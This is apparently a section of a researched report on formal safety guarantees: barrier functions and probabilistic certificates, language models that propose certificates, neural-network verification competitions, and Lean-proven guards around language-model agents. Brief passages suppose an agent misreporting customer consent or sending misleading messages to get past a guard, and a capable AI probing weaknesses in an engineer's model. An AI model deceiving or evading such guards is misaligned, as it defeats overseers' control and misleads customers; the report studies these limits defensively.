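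With a probabilistic bound, the system doesn't have to plan for the worst road. If 1% of stops happen on roads worse than the model assumes, the guarantee holds for the other 99%, so a fleet that makes a million stops a day makes 10,000 of them without a guarantee. The 1% is also estimated from past driving, and Aguilar Martín's experiment shows what can go wrong when a planner chooses the situations. A delivery system that learns to prefer empty roads may choose some that are empty because they are icy.

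Both methods are more practical in a narrow domain. ARIA's original criteria favoured systems that scientists already understand, that engineers can measure, and that aren't highly sensitive to small differences in starting conditions. Electricity grids may meet these criteria, but most of the examples that worry Dickson don't, so success with a grid would provide little evidence about a system that might manipulate people or help someone design a pathogen.

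Monitoring with a backup controller can catch some of the remaining errors, but the warning has to come early enough. If the car detects the wet road only when braking slows it less than expected, it still needs 50 metres to stop. If a rain sensor makes it slow down to 15 m/s beforehand, it can stop in 28 metres.

Engineering history suggests that these methods can achieve a lot together. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Better steel and regular inspections must have helped too. Approximate models with safety margins were enough to make collapses rare, without proof that any bridge would stand. However, a capable AI system, unlike a bridge, might search for weaknesses in the engineer's model.

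The experiments show that AI can write accurate models of small worlds when someone supplies the rules and a referee has the right answers. Aguilar Martín's results partly support Dickson's doubts, because they show that a model can be almost always right and still fail in the cases that matter. But none of these experiments required an AI system to model a physical machine well enough to support a safety proof, so they can't settle whether AI can do so.

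For now, Dickson's argument seems strongest for people and societies, and weakest for machines that engineers already understand and can run with a safety margin. Ammann partly concedes this in the revised ARIA plan, suggesting that verification in fields such as epidemiology, climate and macroeconomics may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof that an epidemic model doesn't contradict itself would help its users, but it would not guarantee anything about the next epidemic.

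## Safety certificates for controllers and neural networks

Even if engineers trust their model of a machine, someone has to prove that the machine stays safe in that model. Simulations can't cover every starting state or an unlimited running time, so control engineers look for a function whose behaviour over one step implies safety for all time. AI can now find many such functions, mostly for small systems whose equations people have supplied.

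### Barrier functions

A barrier function B gives every state of a system a number and meets three conditions:

1. B is at most zero in every starting state.
2. B is above zero in every unsafe state.
3. No single step leads from a state where B is at most zero to a state where it is above zero.

Safety follows by induction. B is at most zero at the start, and if it is at most zero after k steps, the third condition keeps it at most zero after k + 1 steps. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state, because B is above zero in every unsafe state. The proof does not require calculating the system's path.

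Take the braking car again, approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s on a wet road, where it can lose at least 4 m/s of speed every second. If v is its speed and d the gap in metres, let

B = v²/8 − d,

which is the braking distance minus the gap. After a collision d is negative, so B is above zero. If the car starts at least 50 metres away, B starts at 50 − 50 = 0 or less.

The third condition depends on the controller. Suppose it decides every tenth of a second whether to keep the car's speed or brake. It keeps the speed if the gap is at least 52 metres, and otherwise brakes to a stop. At constant speed the car travels 2 metres in a step, so B rises by 2, from −2 or lower to at most 0. If the car brakes with deceleration a and travels s metres in a step, B changes by s(1 − a/4), so it doesn't rise when a is at least 4. All three conditions then hold, and the car never hits the obstacle.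 On ice with a = 1, B would rise by 0.75 for every metre of braking, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Certificates with probabilities

In some random systems, no controller can rule out every accident. A probabilistic certificate is a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most V's starting value, so if V starts at 0.02, the chance is at most 2%.

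To see why, we can average V over many runs, each of which stops if it reaches an unsafe state. After any number of steps, this average is no higher than V's starting value. Each run that became unsafe adds at least 1 to the total and no run adds a negative amount, so the share of unsafe runs can't be larger than the average.

Suppose a robot near a ledge has a 20% chance of moving one step towards it and an 80% chance of moving one step away. If d is its distance from the ledge in steps, V = (¼)ᵈ is a valid safety certificate. A step towards the ledge multiplies V by 4 and a step away divides it by 4, so the average after one step is 0.2 × 4V + 0.8 × V/4 = V. Since V is 1 at the ledge, a robot that starts three steps away has at most a 1 in 64 chance (1.6%) of falling, however long it walks. By contrast, the guarantee (1 − ε)ⁿ from the guaranteed safe AI paper gets weaker with every step.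 But the certificate depends on the model. If the real chance of a step towards the ledge is 30%, the chance of falling is (3/7)³, or about 8%, five times the certificate's limit.

Neural networks can also serve as the function V. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains them for systems that move continuously under random disturbances. The certificate guarantees a probability of at least 1 − 1/β that the system reaches its goal without passing through an unsafe state. Here β is a number in the certificate's conditions, and β = 50 gives a probability of at least 98%.

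### Language models that propose certificates

Finding a barrier function is usually much harder than checking one. Traditionally, an engineer chooses a type of formula, such as a polynomial of a certain degree, and an optimization program searches for suitable coefficients. The computation required grows quickly with the number of state variables. A language model can instead write a complete formula. A solver then searches for a state that violates one of the conditions, and any such state goes back to the model as feedback.

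Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, tested this on 100 systems with one to eight state variables. In one of the simplest, each step takes the point (x₁, x₂) to (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁). The starting states have x₁ between 0.1 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.55, while the unsafe states have x₁ between 0.45 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.6 and 1. The method found

B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5.

This function is at most −0.0375 in the starting states and at least 0.0625 in the unsafe ones, and each step divides x₁² + x₂² by 10,000. Few engineers would need help with this system, but 68 of the 100 systems also required the language model to design a controller, and some had four or more state variables and sines in their equations.

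*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model on a harder collection, with Lean as a second checker. It covers stability as well as safety.

| Benchmark | Proposing model | Systems with a verified certificate |
|---|---|---|
| BarrierBench | GPT-4o | 46 of 100 |
| BarrierBench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 90 of 100 |
| LLM2Cert, all tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 81 of 105 |
| LLM2Cert, safety tasks only | GPT-5.6 Sol | 45 of 54 |

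Feedback made a large difference. With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the BarrierBench systems instead of 90.

The lower percentage in the later work reflects stricter conditions and harder systems. The BarrierBench checker sometimes replaced a function such as sine with a polynomial approximation, so the proof was about a slightly different system. Cao and colleagues required proofs about the original equations. Their method also solved eight of the ten systems that BarrierBench had reported as unsolved.

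One of their examples has two state variables, a starting region within 0.6 of the origin and an unsafe disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a controller and the circle of radius 1 around the origin as the boundary between safe and unsafe. In a system that moves continuously, B must be falling wherever it equals zero, so here the motion must point inwards everywhere on the circle. This condition contained a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time checking it. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote a Lean proof, which the kernel accepted on the third attempt. As in AlphaProof Code, the agent could write the proof but not change the statement.

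Solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions behind the 81 verified certificates, and Lean settled the other 43. The team also tried to check all 81 certificates with Lean alone and succeeded for 64. For most of these systems, people can therefore already rely on Lean's small kernel without trusting a solver.

Cao and colleagues also ran FOSSIL 2.0, an older tool that trains a neural network to be the certificate and uses a solver to search for violations. FOSSIL 2.0 found certificates for 8 of the 49 systems it supports, and only 5 of these passed a check against the exact conditions. LLM2Cert solved 38 of the same 49.

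Another approach is to train a language model for the task. There was no large collection of systems with known certificates to train on, so Ren and Zhao (2026) worked backwards to create one in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*. They picked a random polynomial B, then constructed equations of motion that combine movement that lowers B with movement that leaves it unchanged. B can't rise in such a system, so it is a valid certificate. An engineer who needs a certificate for a real machine can't use this method, because the equations have to fit the machine.

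In all three projects, people or a program supplied the equations of motion, so the results don't show whether AI can model a machine itself. They are good evidence that it can find certificates, but only for systems that are small by engineering standards. A drone that can move and turn freely has at least 12 state variables (its position, its orientation and how fast each is changing), while the largest system in BarrierBench has eight. LLM2Cert succeeded on 66 of 80 systems from the literature but only 15 of the 25 that the team added, most of which have five or more variables.

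### Proofs about neural networks

If a neural network controls a machine, a proof that the machine is safe has to cover the network's behaviour. Verification tools start from a range of possible inputs and calculate which outputs are possible. The simplest method tracks each neuron's range separately, so it can overestimate the range of outputs. Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and two neurons both copy it. Subtracting one from the other always gives 0, but the method uses only their separate ranges and gives a result between −0.2 and 0.2. These errors build up, and after many layers the calculated range may be too wide to prove anything.

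Better tools track how neurons depend on the inputs and split hard problems into cases. A common type of neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so a tool can treat the two cases separately. Thirty neurons that could be in either case allow over a billion combinations, but a good tool can rule out many at once.

The main test of these tools is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe its tasks, which include:

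| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence's paraphrases get the same label |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | The advice follows set rules over ranges of positions and speeds |
| Power-grid predictions | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predictions break the grid's limits by no more than a tolerance |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label |
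| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing between one pixel and all of them doesn't change the label |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The competition counts all of these as "verified", but 1,182 were counterexamples, which show that the property is false. The other 1,982 were proofs. The largest network was the same in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), so recent progress has been more in the range of problems than in network size.

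Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems with no answers that the organizers counted as wrong. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it with Claude Code in two months. AI can evidently write good verifiers for neural networks as well as for Lean, but unlike con-leche, Vibecheck has not been proved correct.

That matters because these tools generally give a verdict without a proof that others can check. The organizers want to require such proofs eventually. In 2026, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding also causes problems, because many tools assume exact arithmetic, whereas processors round numbers. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another.

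Networks designed for easy verification can also be less useful. Developers trained one network to resist changes of 2/255 per pixel. It labelled 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could guarantee the correct label for 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the tool could guarantee 35% for a similar network, which labelled 57% correctly.

A few tasks in the competition are closer to safety certificates. Nine control problems, with two to six state variables, each combine a neural controller, the equations of motion and a neural barrier function into one network, which the tool has to check for every state. In another task, a small network stands in for the equations of a drone's flight, so a proof about the drone's stability is only as accurate as that approximation. Sasaki et al. (2026) describe a related competition that covers only networks that steer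 a system over time.

### How far this is from a frontier model

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGGNet16 and more than two million times as many as the competition's small vision transformers. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, has 671 billion. Developers of the leading models usually don't publish their sizes, but the gap is unlikely to be smaller.

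Stating the property to be proved may be a bigger obstacle than size. Nobody has a formula for "the answer helps no one make a weapon", though "the label doesn't change" is easy to write as one. The competition's sentence classifier shows how hard it is even to approximate a property about meaning. It is meant to recognize, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the small classifier labels the result. The proof covers every point in a box around the known paraphrases, but a new paraphrase could fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

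Another line of work tries to use an understanding of how a network works to prove things about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross (later a co-founder of Theorem) and colleagues, studied very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that were trained to output the largest of several numbers. Running such a network on every input proves how accurate it is, but there are already 16.8 million possible inputs for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and the total grows exponentially with the length of the list.

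The alternative is to work out how the network does the task. If its attention mechanism picks out the largest number, a proof can use that fact and calculate the largest error the rest of the network could cause. This takes far less computation, but the guaranteed accuracy may be lower. The researchers found that more faithful explanations give better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to test explanations of neural networks, and lists two successors, Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025).

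Unexplained remainders are a serious problem for this approach. Suppose a network has 100 leftover terms, each between −0.1 and 0.1, that follow no known pattern. If their signs are random, their sum is typically about 1 or less in size, but a proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues call these remainders "compounding structureless errors" and suggest that future work might replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. That could scale better, but it would no longer be a proof, and it would offer little protection against an adversary who searches for the worst case. The transformers they studied had a single layer and lacked components that nearly all language models have.

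### Proofs about the software around an agent

There appears to be no published machine-checked proof that a deployed language model will never give a certain kind of answer or choose a certain kind of action. Three papers from October and November 2026 contain Lean proofs about language-model agents, but these proofs cover the software around the model.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that checks each action an agent tries to take, such as exchanging a customer's purchase, against a policy written in Lean. The guard comes with a proof that it allows exactly the actions the policy permits. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, agents without the guard took at least 33 forbidden actions, and agents with it took none. When the guard also gave feedback, the agents' success at their tasks didn't change significantly. The feedback can include a similar action and a proof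 that the policy permits it.

A guard can enforce its policy correctly and still fail if the policy is flawed. *Tether* (2026) describes a way to prove that a policy achieves its purpose, for example that secret data never reaches the agent. A language model writes the Lean proof, which covers sequences of actions of any length. The proof uses the same induction as for a barrier function, showing that the secret is safe at the start and that no permitted action changes that. If the policy has a gap, the method can instead produce a sequence of actions that leaks the secret.

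*PerMIT* (2026) protects an agent's long-term memory from tampering. Its theorems treat the language model as an arbitrary function, so they hold for any model, including one an attacker has manipulated. For the same reason, they imply nothing about whether the model's answers are true or its advice is good.

These proofs don't rule out harm done through permitted actions. For example, a customer-service agent that is allowed to send messages can send a misleading one. If a policy requires the customer's consent and the agent reports whether the customer consented, a false report could get past the guard. Whoever writes the policy can prevent this by requiring consent to come directly from the customer, but only if they foresee the problem.

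### A barrier function as a guard

The two kinds of proof can be combined. Suppose a neural network far too large to verify drives the car described at the beginning of this section. A guard allows each command only if B would still be at most zero afterwards, and brakes otherwise. The proof by induction then depends only on the guard and the model of the road, so it holds for any network. ARIA's original "gatekeeper" plan was based on similar reasoning.

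This requires accurate measurements of speed and distance, a road no more slippery than assumed in the model, and a safe action that is always available. The car can brake as its safe action, and a customer-service agent can usually decline a request. But when a system gives medical advice, refusing to answer can itself cause harm, and nobody knows how to write B as a function of a patient's condition and the words on the screen.
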